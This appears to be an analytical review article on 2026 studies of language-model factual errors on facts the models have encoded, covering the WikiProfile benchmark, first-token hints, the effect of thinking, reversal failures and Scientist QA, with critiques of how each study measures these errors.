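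It is tempting to read repeated errors as ignorance and varying errors as knowledge that the model fails to use. Neither reading is safe.

A model can repeat a wrong answer even though it gives the right one a substantial probability. Suppose it gives a wrong one-word answer a probability of 80% and the right one 20%. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 squares the ratio between the two, so the wrong answer comes up 94% of the time. The chance that all 15 samples are wrong is 40%, compared with less than 4% at a temperature of 1. Tan and colleagues would record this as a repeated error, although the right answer was the model's second most likely answer.

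Resampling also keeps the wording the same, so it may not fix an error that rewording would. One repeated error in the study was the answer "a new moon" to the question of which phase occurs when the Earth is between the Moon and the Sun. The correct answer is a full moon. A model that makes this mistake may still describe a full moon correctly when asked what one is, in which case it has the fact but has confused two similar ideas.

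In another example, a model asked for the lightest of the widely used structural metals repeatedly answered aluminium, when the answer is magnesium. Tan and colleagues found the same mistake on blogs and suggest that the model may have picked it up in training. If so, it has learned something false, and it may or may not have learned the truth as well. Such misconceptions probably don't explain most repeated errors. Models trained on similar web pages should pick up many of the same ones, but Llama-3.1-70B shared only 5% of Qwen2.5-7B's repeated errors on TriviaQA and 16% on SciQ. This evidence is suggestive at best, because Llama, the larger model, may have learned the truth in some of the other cases. Tan and colleagues leave the causes open.

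A model's answers can vary without any of them being right. A model that has never learned a person's year of birth may guess 1868, 1871 and 1874 in turn, all of them wrong. The study would count this as an inconsistent error, just as it would if the answers alternated between right and wrong. The fall in inconsistent errors in larger models could therefore mean that they have learned more facts, that they recall the same facts more reliably, or both.

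The distinction between varying and repeated errors has a clearer use in detecting errors. Semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning of sampled answers varies, works well on varying errors but fails on repeated ones. For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, it ranked a varying error as more doubtful than a right answer 92% of the time. It did so for repeated errors 52% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

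## Facts a model can complete in the original text but not give as an answer

In February 2026, Calderon and colleagues tested whether 13 models had encoded facts by giving them the Wikipedia text leading up to each one. This text helps a model with the fact itself, whereas rewording a question or sampling more answers only gives it extra attempts. Without the text and without thinking, GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models failed to recall about a quarter to a third of the facts, although they had encoded nearly all of them. Roughly nine in ten of their errors were therefore on facts they had encoded.

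Part of that gap comes from the tests, because a model counts as encoding a fact if it passes one of two tasks, but counts as able to recall it only if it answers all four questions correctly.

### Ten questions about one fact

The benchmark, WikiProfile, has 2,150 facts with ten questions each. The paper's running example is that the band Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk, a club in Manchester.

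Two of the ten tasks test encoding. In the first, the model has to complete a passage about Oasis that breaks off just before the name of the club. In the second, a question about the club replaces the unfinished sentence. The researchers added this version because models trained to answer questions often continue a passage in some other reasonable way. They kept thinking off in both tasks to make it harder for a model to work out the answer from other facts.

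Four questions test recall without the passage. Two are direct questions, which ask for what comes later in the Wikipedia text, such as "Where did Oasis play their first show?" The other two are reverse questions, which ask for what comes earlier, such as "Which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club?" Each direction has one question close to Wikipedia's wording and one in conversational English. The remaining four tasks repeat these questions as multiple choice, with four options.

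Each model answered every question eight times at a temperature of 1, both with and without thinking, which produced about 4.5 million answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded them, and a second grader based on GPT-5 agreed with it on 98.2% of a sample of 4,160. A model passes a question if more than half of its graded answers are right. Refusals and answers that are right but too vague count neither for nor against it.

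The results sort each fact into one of five profiles:

| Profile | Passes either encoding task | Passes all four questions without thinking | Passes all four with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | Yes or no |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | No |
| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes |
| Encoding failure | No | No | No |

A fact counts as known here if the model encodes it, so a known-fact error is an encoded fact for which the model fails at least one of the four questions.

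### Shares for individual models

The paper's appendix lists the percentage of facts in each profile, from which the known-fact share can be calculated. With thinking, the known-fact errors are the recall failures and the ignorance errors are the encoding failures. Without thinking, the known-fact errors also include the facts that a model recalls only by thinking, and the ignorance errors also include the few that it infers. The first three columns of figures below are percentages of all facts.

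| Model | Encoding failures | Known-fact errors, no thinking | Known-fact errors, thinking | Share, no thinking | Share, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6% | 25.8% | 10.9% | 93% | 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.5% | 31.1% | 18.1% | 92% | 88% |
| GPT-5 | 4.0% | 33.7% | 12.2% | 88% | 75% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.8% | 35.5% | 17.6% | 82% | 72% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.1% | 29.9% | 19.6% | 87% | 83% |
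| GPT-5-mini | 14.0% | 39.3% | 19.0% | 70% | 58% |

The thinking columns make the models look slightly better than they are, because they count a fact as a failure only if the model misses it both with and without thinking. Models sometimes miss a fact with thinking that they can recall without it, and the columns leave out those misses.

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro have almost the same share, although Gemini 2.5 Pro fails on two-thirds more encoded facts when thinking is on. Both have so few encoding failures that the improvement barely changes the share. Gemini 3 Pro's 1.6% is only about 34 facts, so a few misclassified facts could change its share by several points.

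### Larger models in the Gemma family

Google's Gemma 3 models come in four sizes, which makes it possible to compare models of different size from the same family. These results are without thinking:

| Parameters | Encoding failures | Known-fact errors | Known-fact share | Error rate on encoded facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 85.2% | 13.5% | 14% | 94% |
| 4 billion | 56.7% | 32.5% | 36% | 76% |
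| 12 billion | 35.3% | 40.2% | 53% | 63% |
| 27 billion | 23.1% | 40.2% | 63% | 53% |

Calderon and colleagues emphasise the third and fourth columns, where known-fact errors triple and become the main kind of error as models grow. They conclude that scaling improves what a model stores but not necessarily what it can access. The last column suggests that scaling improves access too, since the smallest model recalls almost none of the few facts it encodes and the largest recalls about half. Known-fact errors become more common only because larger models encode so many more facts.

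In this family, the error rate fell as models got larger, even though larger models also store rarer facts. Size therefore seems to help recall, but even the 27-billion-parameter model has a far higher error rate than Gemini 3 Pro's 26%.

### One pass out of two, four out of four

Suppose a model has a 92% chance of passing each task, independently of the others and whether or not it sees the passage. It would pass at least one of the two encoding tasks for 99.4% of facts. But it would pass all four recall questions for only 72% (0.92⁴), and nearly all of the other 28% would count as recall failures. Although the passage makes no difference to this hypothetical model, its results would be similar to those of Gemini 3 Pro, which encoded 98% of the facts and failed to recall 26%.

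*When a Model Gets a Fact Wrong* (2026), a commentary on the study, also objects that a loose test of storage and a strict test of retrieval will produce a gap whatever the model is like. The size of the gap depends on how strongly the four results are correlated. If the two wordings of each question always gave the same result, the imaginary model would fail on 15% of facts instead of 28%.

To check whether their conclusions depend on the pass mark for a single question, the researchers raised it from more than half of the answers to as high as 99%. The strongest models still encoded nearly all the facts, so the high encoding rate doesn't depend on questions the models answered correctly only slightly more than half the time. The check didn't change the rule of one out of two and four out of four.

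GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it encoded, and both reverse questions for 74%. Direct questions have the same answers as the encoding tasks, so the 17% of facts it missed on them is the fairer estimate of what it loses without the passage. Requiring it to pass all four questions doubles that figure to 35%.

These figures also imply that GPT-5 failed in both directions on about 8% of encoded facts (17% plus 26%, minus 35%). In more than three-quarters of its recall failures, it answered correctly in the other direction under both wordings. If only failures in both directions counted as errors, the share of GPT-5's errors without thinking that involve known facts would fall from 88% to about 60%, assuming it failed both ways on every fact it had not encoded.

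These percentages are shares of facts, not of answers, so they don't give the chance that a user gets a wrong reply. A fact counts as a failure if the model fails even one of its four questions. But a model can give three wrong answers out of eight to every question and still count as knowing the fact.

The wording of the questions may also contribute to the failures. Calderon and colleagues ran 104 statistical tests comparing Wikipedia-like and conversational wording and found no significant difference. But those tests compare overall results, and a model can pass equally often under two wordings while failing on different facts, much as happened with the prompts of Simhi and colleagues. Requiring a pass under both wordings can therefore add failures even if neither wording is harder.

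### Rare facts

To see how popularity affects recall, the researchers compared facts from the least-visited fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, a gap of 5 points. Without thinking, it recalled 63.3% of the rare facts it had encoded and 84.6% of the popular ones, a gap of 21 points. The gap was larger in recall than in encoding for 10 of the 13 models. The exceptions were the three smallest Gemma models, which often had not encoded the rare facts.

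Earlier research usually explained poor performance on rare facts as a lack of capacity to store them. Calderon and colleagues argue that the strongest models now store most rare facts but struggle to retrieve them. *When a Model Gets a Fact Wrong* argues that the popularity result survives the objection about loose and strict tests, because both gaps would rise and fall together if the result were just an artefact.

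That defence doesn't work, because a test that almost every fact passes hides differences between facts, and a strict one magnifies them. Suppose a model passes each task 96% of the time on popular facts and 89% of the time on rare ones, again independently and with no benefit from the passage. The gap between popular and rare facts would be 1 point under the one-out-of-two rule and 22 points under the four-out-of-four rule. The pattern even reverses when the measured results are compared as ratios. Rare facts were eleven times as likely as popular ones to be missing from Gemini 3 Pro (5.5% against 0.5%), but only about 2.4 times as likely to fail recall once encoded.

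A count of failures supports the researchers' view better than the two gaps do. Gemini 3 Pro failed on about 40% of the rare facts, and it had encoded about 86% of the facts it failed on. That 86% also depends on the all-four rule, but encoding failures are so few that they would probably still be a minority under a milder rule.

### Reversed questions

A model can learn a fact in one direction and be unable to give it in the other. Berglund and colleagues documented this "reversal curse" in 2024, finding that models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often could not answer "What is B?" The "A is B" shorthand can mislead, as *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out, because swapping two names does not always produce a valid question. This problem arises in WikiProfile. The film *There's Still Tomorrow* premiered at the 18th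 Rome Film Festival, but many other films may have too, so the reverse question also has to name the director.

Twelve of the 13 models did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones. The disadvantage disappeared in multiple choice, where nine models did better on the reverse version. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models hold the association in both directions and that the reversal curse is a failure of recall.

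A correct multiple-choice answer doesn't quite establish that a model has stored a link from the Boardwalk club to Oasis. If "Oasis" is one of the options, the model can start from the band and check whether its first gig was at the Boardwalk, which is the direction in which it learned the fact.

Experiments with controlled training data suggest that the reverse link may be missing. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) traced the failures to the order in which training presented the facts, rather than to trouble understanding inverse relations. Training on both orders nearly eliminated the difference between the two directions. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026) studied models trained with a method that let them answer in both directions, and found that the internal representations of the forward and reverse fact were far apart, as if the model had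 stored them separately. If large commercial models work similarly, some failures on reverse questions are more a lack of knowledge than a failure to recall it, and WikiProfile's share of known facts is too high.

Thinking reduced GPT-5's disadvantage on reverse questions from 9 points to 2 with no further training. This fits the recall explanation, but thinking could instead work the same way as the list of options, by letting the model name candidate bands and check each one in the learned direction.

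The encoding tasks have the same answers as the direct questions, so selecting only encoded facts could favour the direct questions. The researchers checked for this by repeating the comparison on all facts, and by comparing answers of the same type, such as people with people. Reverse questions were still harder in both checks.

### What thinking recovers

Models trained to think before answering recovered 40–65% of the encoded facts that they had failed to recall directly. According to the appendix, GPT-5 recovered 64%, Gemini 3 Pro 58% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 42%. Among models without this training, GPT-4.1 recovered 34% and the largest Gemma model 21% when instructed to think step by step. The thinking-trained models gained less than 20% on facts they had not encoded. Thinking also helped most where recall was weakest. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20 points for rare facts and 11 points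 for popular ones.

Thinking could help in at least three ways. It could make the answers more varied, so that a right one turns up more often. It could also let the model infer the answer from other facts, or help it retrieve an answer it has stored.

More variety in the answers can't explain the results for the thinking-trained models, because they became more consistently right on the same question, as well as more likely to be right at least once in eight attempts. It is consistent with the results for the Gemma models with 4 billion parameters or more, because thinking step by step made them more likely to give the right answer at least once but less likely to give it reliably.

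It is harder to rule out that the model infers the fact instead of retrieving it. Calderon and colleagues argue that retrieval is the simpler explanation because their facts need no chain of reasoning. But they also describe how a model that has never stored the fact about Oasis could infer it, by recalling that the band formed in Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a Manchester club where new bands played. The low recovery rate for unencoded facts doesn't rule out inference, since a model that lacks a fact probably lacks many of the related facts too. The researchers partly accept this.

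*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the better evidence on why thinking helps. It tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B on two sets of 1,000 questions, most of which ask for a single fact. One set was a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, and the other came from EntityQuestions, which builds its questions from templates. Each model answered each question up to 100 times. With thinking, the models gave correct answers that did not appear in 100 attempts without it. In some cases, thinking nearly doubled the number of questions a model answered correctly at least once.

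The researchers then replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy on a single answer rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on SimpleQA, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the benefit came partly from the length of the text and not just from switching thinking on. Each additional token gives the model another round of computation before it must answer. On SimpleQA, however, accuracy fell again when the filler text was longer than about 2,000 tokens.

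The content of the thinking also matters. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts that the model had mentioned while thinking, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave the rest back to the model with thinking turned off. These facts helped more than filler text of similar length. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal without thinking, the model gave a wrong name, but it answered correctly when given its own list of the first nine kings. The list does not imply who came tenth, so it seems to have helped the model recall the name more than infer it.

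A model's thinking can also include false statements. On SimpleQA, 41.4% of answers were right when every checkable fact in the thinking was correct, compared with 26.4% when at least one was wrong. Harder questions probably account for much of that difference, since they lead to errors in both the thinking and the answer. A smaller difference remained between answers to the same question.

Even with thinking on, GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models failed to recall 11–12% of facts, but further training might help models recall some of these. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested four reasoning models on TriviaQA and Natural Questions and found that, by default, they don't reason as well as they could when recalling facts. Training that rewarded right answers improved this reasoning.

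### Whether the passage helps a model guess

A passage is a much bigger hint than the single token that Sok and colleagues supply, so a model could use it to guess a fact it never learned. The model would then probably fail the questions without the passage, and the fact would be wrongly counted as a recall failure instead of an encoding failure. If Gemini 3 Pro had guessed just 5% of the facts this way and failed the questions about all of them with thinking on, its known-fact share would fall from 87% to 47%.

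Calderon and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro propose 33,709 possible answers from the opening paragraphs of 10,000 Wikipedia pages. Gemini then screened the answers with three prompts, which kept about 36%. Two of the prompts checked that the passage allowed only one correct completion. The third rejected answers that common sense could supply, such as completing a passage on the Nobel Prize in Literature with the fact that it is one of the five Nobel Prizes.

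The researchers later used Google Search to discard ambiguous questions. They also checked by hand 237 facts on which each of the four strongest models had failed at least one question, and removed 43. In a further sample of 50 facts that three of the four models had missed, they found three that were faulty.

The screening could let guessable facts through. One of the prompt's examples of an acceptable fact is that the Panathenaic Stadium in Athens hosted the opening and closing ceremonies of the first modern Olympics. According to the prompt, the location hints at the Olympics, but the word "first" makes the question difficult enough. A model that had never read about the stadium might well guess the answer. Sampling eight answers would not expose the guess, because the model could make the same one each time.

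The smallest Gemma model failed to complete 85% of the same passages, which suggests that few of them were easy to guess. Larger models know more about the world and can guess better, so this result does not set an upper limit on how often GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro guessed correctly. A more direct test would use passages about events after a model's training data ends, where any correct completion would have to come from guessing or inference.

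### Beyond Wikipedia and the original 13 models

The encoding rates are high partly because the researchers wanted facts that even small models were likely to have encoded, so they used Wikipedia, which most developers include in their training data. A benchmark like this contains few facts that a strong model has never learned, which raises the share of known facts.

If Gemini 3 Pro had encoded only half of the facts in a harder set and still failed to recall 26% of those, its share without thinking would be 21% by the share formula, instead of 93%. Its error rate on encoded facts would probably be higher on such a set, but the share would reach only 27% even at the 37% error rate it had on rare Wikipedia facts. The researchers caution that their findings may not carry over to other sources.

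The newest models in the study, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, date from late 2025. The paper appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. Calderon and colleagues summarised it for Google Research in August, with the same figures and no additional models. Other researchers have since studied the question with different tests.

*Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) asked 32 models 1,094 questions about obscure facts for which sources give more than one account. The three strongest models failed to give any verified answer only 2–3% of the time, but the best open-weight model with more than a trillion parameters gave every documented account for only 52% of the questions. The study does not test encoding, so it can't confirm or refute the WikiProfile shares, but it again shows that results can depend heavily on whether a test accepts any right answer or requires all of them.

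*Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) found that a model can get worse at producing facts without getting correspondingly worse at recognising them. After additional training in a specialised field, a model's score on TriviaQA fell from 65% to 44%, while its scores on two multiple-choice tests stayed level or rose slightly. The multiple-choice tests use different questions from TriviaQA, so this comparison alone does not show that the model could still recognise the answers it had stopped giving.

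## Errors that the first token of the answer corrects

A passage from Wikipedia can help a model work out an answer as well as recall it. In October 2026, Sok and colleagues gave models a much smaller hint by starting their replies with the first token of the correct answer and letting them write the rest. This corrected 40–50% of errors in 13 of the 16 open models they tested, and 22–33% in the three weakest. But even one token can give an answer away. The strictest count their data allow includes 21–23% of errors in the two models they examined most closely.

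### How the hint works

Suppose a model splits "Paris" into the tokens "P" and "aris", and answers "London" when asked which city hosted the 1900 Olympics. The researchers repeat the prompt with "P" already placed at the start of the reply, and the model continues by greedy decoding. The hint has corrected the error if the model adds "aris", but not if it adds "rague" to make "Prague".

It makes sense to intervene at the first token because a model is usually least certain there. Gabriel and Wang (*The First Token Knows*, 2026) measured how widely three models with 7–8 billion parameters spread their probability over possible first tokens. This measure ranked a right answer as more certain than a wrong one 82% of the time on average, compared with 79% for checking the answer against ten more samples.

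The main results leave out questions with single-token answers, about a tenth of the English ones, because the hint gives the whole answer. Even on these questions, the models scored only 86–93% with the hint, because they sometimes kept writing, for example turning "Cow" into "Cowpox".

### Sixteen models in three families

The English questions came from TriviaQA, Natural Questions and WebQuestions, a set built from Google's search suggestions. The researchers told the models to answer without explanation and showed them five solved examples. Another language model graded the replies. The last column of the table gives the percentage of right answers that became wrong when the researchers added the hint.

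| Model | Wrong without the hint | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 270M | 94% | 21.6% | 37.2% |
| Gemma-3 1B | 80% | 32.7% | 18.8% |
| Gemma-3 4B | 57% | 41.4% | 9.3% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 42% | 43.3% | 6.4% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 33% | 44.6% | 4.9% |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 67% | 44.2% | 12.4% |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 48% | 48.6% | 8.1% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 38% | 46.3% | 5.5% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 25% | 46.7% | 4.2% |
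| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 85% | 31.9% | 19.3% |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 70% | 40.5% | 12.2% |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 64% | 42.4% | 11.6% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 53% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | 41% | 43.0% | 7.0% |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | 40% | 42.9% | 6.2% |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 32% | 44.5% | 4.8% |

Larger models make far fewer errors, but the hint corrects about the same fraction of them. Larger models still recall what they know more reliably, if we assume that a model knows every fact it answers correctly with or without the hint. Under that assumption, the Llama models' error rate on known facts falls from 47% at 1 billion parameters to 13% at 70 billion. The share of errors that involve known facts stays level because larger models also make fewer errors on facts they don't know.

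In the largest model of each family, 15–19% of errors remained even when the researchers supplied the entire answer, token by token. In Llama-3.1-70B, the first token alone corrected 58% of the errors that some part of the answer could correct.

Grading adds some uncertainty. One of the researchers checked 200 of Llama-3.1-8B's replies in four languages and found that the grader had accepted one wrong reply and rejected 13 right ones. Of the 48 replies it rejected when the model had no hint, four were right, so some "corrected" errors were probably never errors. But the grader rejected right answers more often when the model had the hint, so overall it probably understated the hint's benefit.

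### Errors that begin correctly

The hint changes nothing if the model has already chosen the right first token. In an earlier study, *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) looked for errors in which the model gave a probability of at least 0.2 to tokens that could begin the right answer. These made up 16% of all errors in the smallest instruction-tuned models, 41% in Qwen2.5-72B and 47% in Llama-3.1-70B.

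About four-fifths of these errors began with a right token and went wrong later, such as "Adam Levine" for "Adam Smith". They are weak evidence of knowledge, because "Adam" begins many names and a model may choose it without favouring Smith. Many may also be correct answers marked wrong, because the study graded answers by comparing strings instead of using a language model. It marked Llama-3.1-70B right on only 45% of questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, while in the later experiment the same model scored 91% on TriviaQA and 54% on Natural Questions. Only about 7% of errors in that later experiment began with the expected first token.

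The remaining fifth are clearer near misses, in which the correct first token had a substantial probability but another token had a higher one. They made up 3% of all errors in the smallest models and 6–10% in the largest.

### Seven languages

Sok and colleagues repeated the experiment on MKQA, which translates questions from Natural Questions into other languages. The hint raised accuracy for all 16 models in all seven languages they tried. The results for Llama-3.1-70B show how much the effect varies. The fourth column is the net reduction in errors, after subtracting right answers that the hint made wrong.

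| Language | Accuracy without the hint | Accuracy with the hint | Net reduction in errors | First tokens that are one character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 52.4% | 72.6% | 43% | 20% |
| Spanish | 47.7% | 69.9% | 42% | 22% |
| Japanese | 38.5% | 57.6% | 31% | 50% |
| Korean | 32.2% | 50.3% | 27% | 65% |
| Arabic | 28.4% | 43.6% | 21% | 38% |
| Chinese | 38.0% | 50.7% | 20% | 64% |
| Russian | 43.5% | 52.4% | 16% | 56% |

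The first token is a weaker hint in some languages than in others, so the fourth column can't be used to rank languages by how much the model knows but fails to recall. Under Llama's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, the first token of an answer averages about three characters in English but two or fewer in the five languages with non-Latin scripts. Answers in those languages also take more tokens, so the first one covers less of the answer.

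Without a hint, the model does better in Russian than in any other language with a non-Latin script, but the hint helps least there. A Russian first token is often a single letter, which rules out far fewer answers than a single Chinese or Korean character. Arabic fits this explanation less well. It has fewer one-character tokens than Japanese, yet the hint helps less, so the model may also know less in Arabic.

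The gain also depends on token length within English. For Qwen-2.5-72B, it was 8 points when the first token was one character long and 17 points when it was four or more.

### Whether the hint reveals knowledge or supplies it

That dependence on length raises the main objection to the method, which is that the hint can supply the missing knowledge. Someone who can name a few Olympic host cities but doesn't know which one hosted in 1900 could guess "Paris" from "P".

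The simplest controls replace the right token with something else. A random token lowered accuracy in every model, by 23 points on average. For the two larger Llama models, the researchers also used the most probable wrong token from the model's own list, which lowered accuracy by 7–15 points, while the right token raised it by 9–23 points on the same questions. The generic opening "Given the question, my answer is:" changed the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B by less than one point. Starting the reply therefore helps only if the start is right. But a person guessing from a list of cities would also do better with the right first letter than with a wrong one, so these controls do not show that the model knew the answer.

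A more demanding test is whether the model can reach the same answers without a hint. The researchers had both Llama models reason step by step and drew 16 replies to each question. Of the errors that the hint had corrected, at least one reply was right for 77% in the 8-billion-parameter model and 62% in the 70-billion-parameter model. Errors corrected both by the hint and in at least one reply make up 36% of all the smaller model's errors and 29% of the larger model's.

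This is less strict than it sounds. Sok and colleagues say that Calderon and colleagues also used one right answer in 16 as the criterion for encoded facts, but Calderon and colleagues switched thinking off for their encoding tasks and required more than half of the graded answers to be right. A model can also guess right by luck in 16 attempts, and a question with few plausible answers is easier both to guess and to solve from a hint. Even if the two tests were unrelated, 27% and 22% of errors would pass both.

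There is some evidence that reasoning helps mostly by improving recall. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman and colleagues found no sign that it helped more on complex questions than on simple ones, which would be expected if the models were deducing the answers. But they tested models trained to think before answering, which the Llama models were not.

### How highly the model already ranked the right start

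The hint works best when the right token was already a strong contender. The table averages the results over all 16 models.

| Rank of the right first token | Corrected by the hint | Share of all errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5% | 7.4% |
| 2–5 | 65.5% | 21.6% |
| 6–50 | 50.7% | 30.0% |
| 51–1,000 | 37.5% | 27.4% |
| Below 1,000 | 30.3% | 13.6% |

Near the top of the ranking, the hint mostly helps the model choose between answers it was already likely to give. Further down, the hint is more likely to supply information the model lacked. The 30% in the last row is hard to interpret, because a low rank does not prove that the model doesn't know the answer. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues found that a model can know an answer, according to a test of its internal states, and still not produce it once in 1,000 samples.

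The strictest count includes a corrected error only if the right first token was already among the model's candidates, meaning the most probable first tokens that together hold 95% of the probability. By this count, 23% of Llama-3.1-8B's errors and 21% of Llama-3.1-70B's are on facts the model knows, about half of the errors that the hint corrects. If every right answer also counts as a known fact, the models get about 12% and 6% of known facts wrong, respectively.

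Even this count is not a firm lower limit, because a very uncertain model's list can contain nine or more candidates, and appearing on such a long list is weak evidence that the model knows the answer. The count also leaves out known facts whose correct first token is not on the list.

### Right and wrong starts of equal probability

To look for knowledge among those remaining questions, the researchers compared right and wrong starts to which the model had given about the same probability. They paired questions that called for the same type of answer, such as a place or a person, and tried each question once with the first token of its own answer and once with that of its partner's. If the answers were Paris and London, for example, both questions might be tried with "P" and with "L". Each token is therefore right for one question and wrong for the other, which cancels out the effect of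 tokens that lead to the same continuation whatever the question, as "Leon" tends to lead to "ardo". In the main comparison, the probabilities of the two starts differed by a factor of at most 2.7.

Four models were more confident after the right start than after the wrong one on 60–67% of questions, compared with the 50% expected by chance if the hint only supplied information. If a model always favours the right start when it knows the fact and favours either one equally often when it does not, this corresponds to knowing 20–33% of the answers. The models had answered some of these questions correctly without a hint, so this figure cannot be added to the 21–23%.

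The preference could also come from looser associations. A question about a French painter may make a French name easier to continue than an American one, even if the model does not know which painter is meant. The type "person" is too broad to rule this out. With narrower types, such as city or country instead of place, the share of pairs in which Llama-3.1-8B favoured the right starts fell only from 72% to 69%. Broad associations therefore explain little of the effect, but closer ones could still contribute.

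Whatever its source, the preference is too weak for the model to correct itself. The researchers had Llama-3.1-8B answer each question starting from 36 different first tokens, one for each letter and digit, then pick the answer with the highest overall probability. The right answer was among the 36 candidates for 64% of questions, but accuracy rose only from 50% to 52%. When the model's original first character was wrong, it continued from the right character more confidently than from a typical alternative 83% of the time, but more confidently than from its original choice only 40% of the time.

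## Errors in harder tasks when the model answers the component questions correctly

A model can know every fact a question depends on and still answer incorrectly. In July 2026, Hu and colleagues measured how often this happens on Scientist QA, a set of 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. When a model chose the wrong scientist, it had answered both component questions about the deciding fact correctly in 36–80% of cases, depending on the model. But every question in the study has only two possible answers, so guessing affects these percentages much more than those from open questions.

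### One description and two scientists

The researchers collected profiles of 9,090 scientists from Wikipedia and kept the pairs whose profiles were most alike. For each pair, Gemini wrote a short description that broadly fits both scientists and added one fact that rules out one of them. GPT then screened the resulting questions for mistakes.

One question offers a choice between Edward Witten and Albert Einstein. It describes a theoretical physicist, mathematician and university teacher who gave the Gibbs Lecture and became a Foreign Member of the Royal Society but never received the Nobel Prize in Physics. Einstein won the prize, so the answer is Witten.

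The researchers asked the model in two separate conversations whether Einstein received the Nobel Prize in Physics and whether Witten did. If the model answers yes for Einstein and no for Witten but still chooses Einstein in the harder task, it has made an error despite answering both component questions correctly. The models could not search the web for any question.

### Results for four model families

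For DeepSeek, "low" and "high" thinking mean the versions without and with reasoning.

| Model | Thinking | Wrong scientist chosen | Both component questions right | Error rate when both are right | Share of errors with both right | Share of errors with both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Low | 23.9% | 76.3% | 19.0% | 60.7% | 1.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | High | 6.2% | 86.3% | 2.6% | 36.3% | 4.9% |
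| DeepSeek V3.2 | Low | 37.2% | 59.5% | 34.5% | 55.1% | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | High | 10.6% | 79.3% | 6.0% | 45.3% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Low | 2.5% | 97.1% | 2.0% | 78.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | High | 3.1% | 97.7% | 2.6% | 80.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | Low | 11.8% | 85.5% | 7.9% | 57.6% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | High | 10.3% | 87.0% | 6.2% | 53.0% | 2.7% |

The share of errors with both right follows from the three columns before it. At low thinking, Claude answered both component questions correctly for 76.34% of the items and chose the wrong scientist in 18.99% of those, which is 14.5% of all items. Its total error rate was 23.90%, so the share is

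0.7634 × 0.1899 / 0.2390 ≈ 61%

More thinking cut Claude's errors from 699 to 182. Errors on tasks where Claude answered both component questions correctly fell by 84%, from 424 to 66, while other errors fell by 58%. The first group's share of all errors therefore dropped from 61% to 36%. DeepSeek showed the same pattern, but less strongly. Thinking probably gives these models a chance to recall the deciding fact before they choose.

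Gemini made 92 errors at high thinking and 73 at low. At both settings, about 80% of its errors were on items where it answered both component questions correctly. It answered both correctly for at least 97% of all items, so few items were left where it could make any other kind of error.

Every model did better when the wrong candidate was the more famous one, so a preference for famous names does not explain the errors. The wrong candidate was more famous in 61% of the questions, judging by Wikipedia page views, page length and links. Claude at low thinking chose wrongly in 17% of these questions, compared with 34% of the rest. The facts that rule out a famous scientist may be easier for models to recall.

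### How guessing affects the shares

At most 5.5% of any model's errors came with wrong answers to both component questions. Hu and colleagues take this to mean that complete ignorance of the relevant facts explains few errors, but the question format would keep this share low anyway. The correct answer is always yes to one component question and no to the other. A model that knows neither answer gets exactly one right if it says yes to both, and gets both wrong only a quarter of the time if it guesses at random. Ignorance should therefore mostly produce one right answer and one wrong one, as happened in 20–59% of the errors.

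A model guessing at random would also get both questions right a quarter of the time. This matters little when the model knows neither answer, because it would get both wrong equally often, and Claude at low thinking got both wrong in only nine of its 699 errors. Guessing is a bigger problem when the model knows one answer and guesses the other, because it would then get both right as often as it got only one right. Claude got only one right in 266 of its errors.

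If every wrong answer to a component question came from a coin toss, the number of errors in which the model knew both answers would be

errors with both right − errors with one right + errors with both wrong

For Claude at low thinking, the corrected count is 424 − 266 + 9 = 167, or 24% of its errors instead of 61%. The corrected share is 56–61% for Gemini, 11–22% for GPT-5.2 and 2–14% for DeepSeek.

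The result for Claude at high thinking is −32, which is impossible, so the correction must be too large in at least that case. Models that don't know an answer often favor yes or no instead of guessing each equally often. When Claude at low thinking got only one component question right, it had answered no to both 73% of the time. In the same situation, DeepSeek without reasoning had answered yes to both 74% of the time. A model may also hold a false belief, such as that Witten won the prize. That belief would make it miss the component question and choose the wrong scientist, without a matching number of lucky passes elsewhere.

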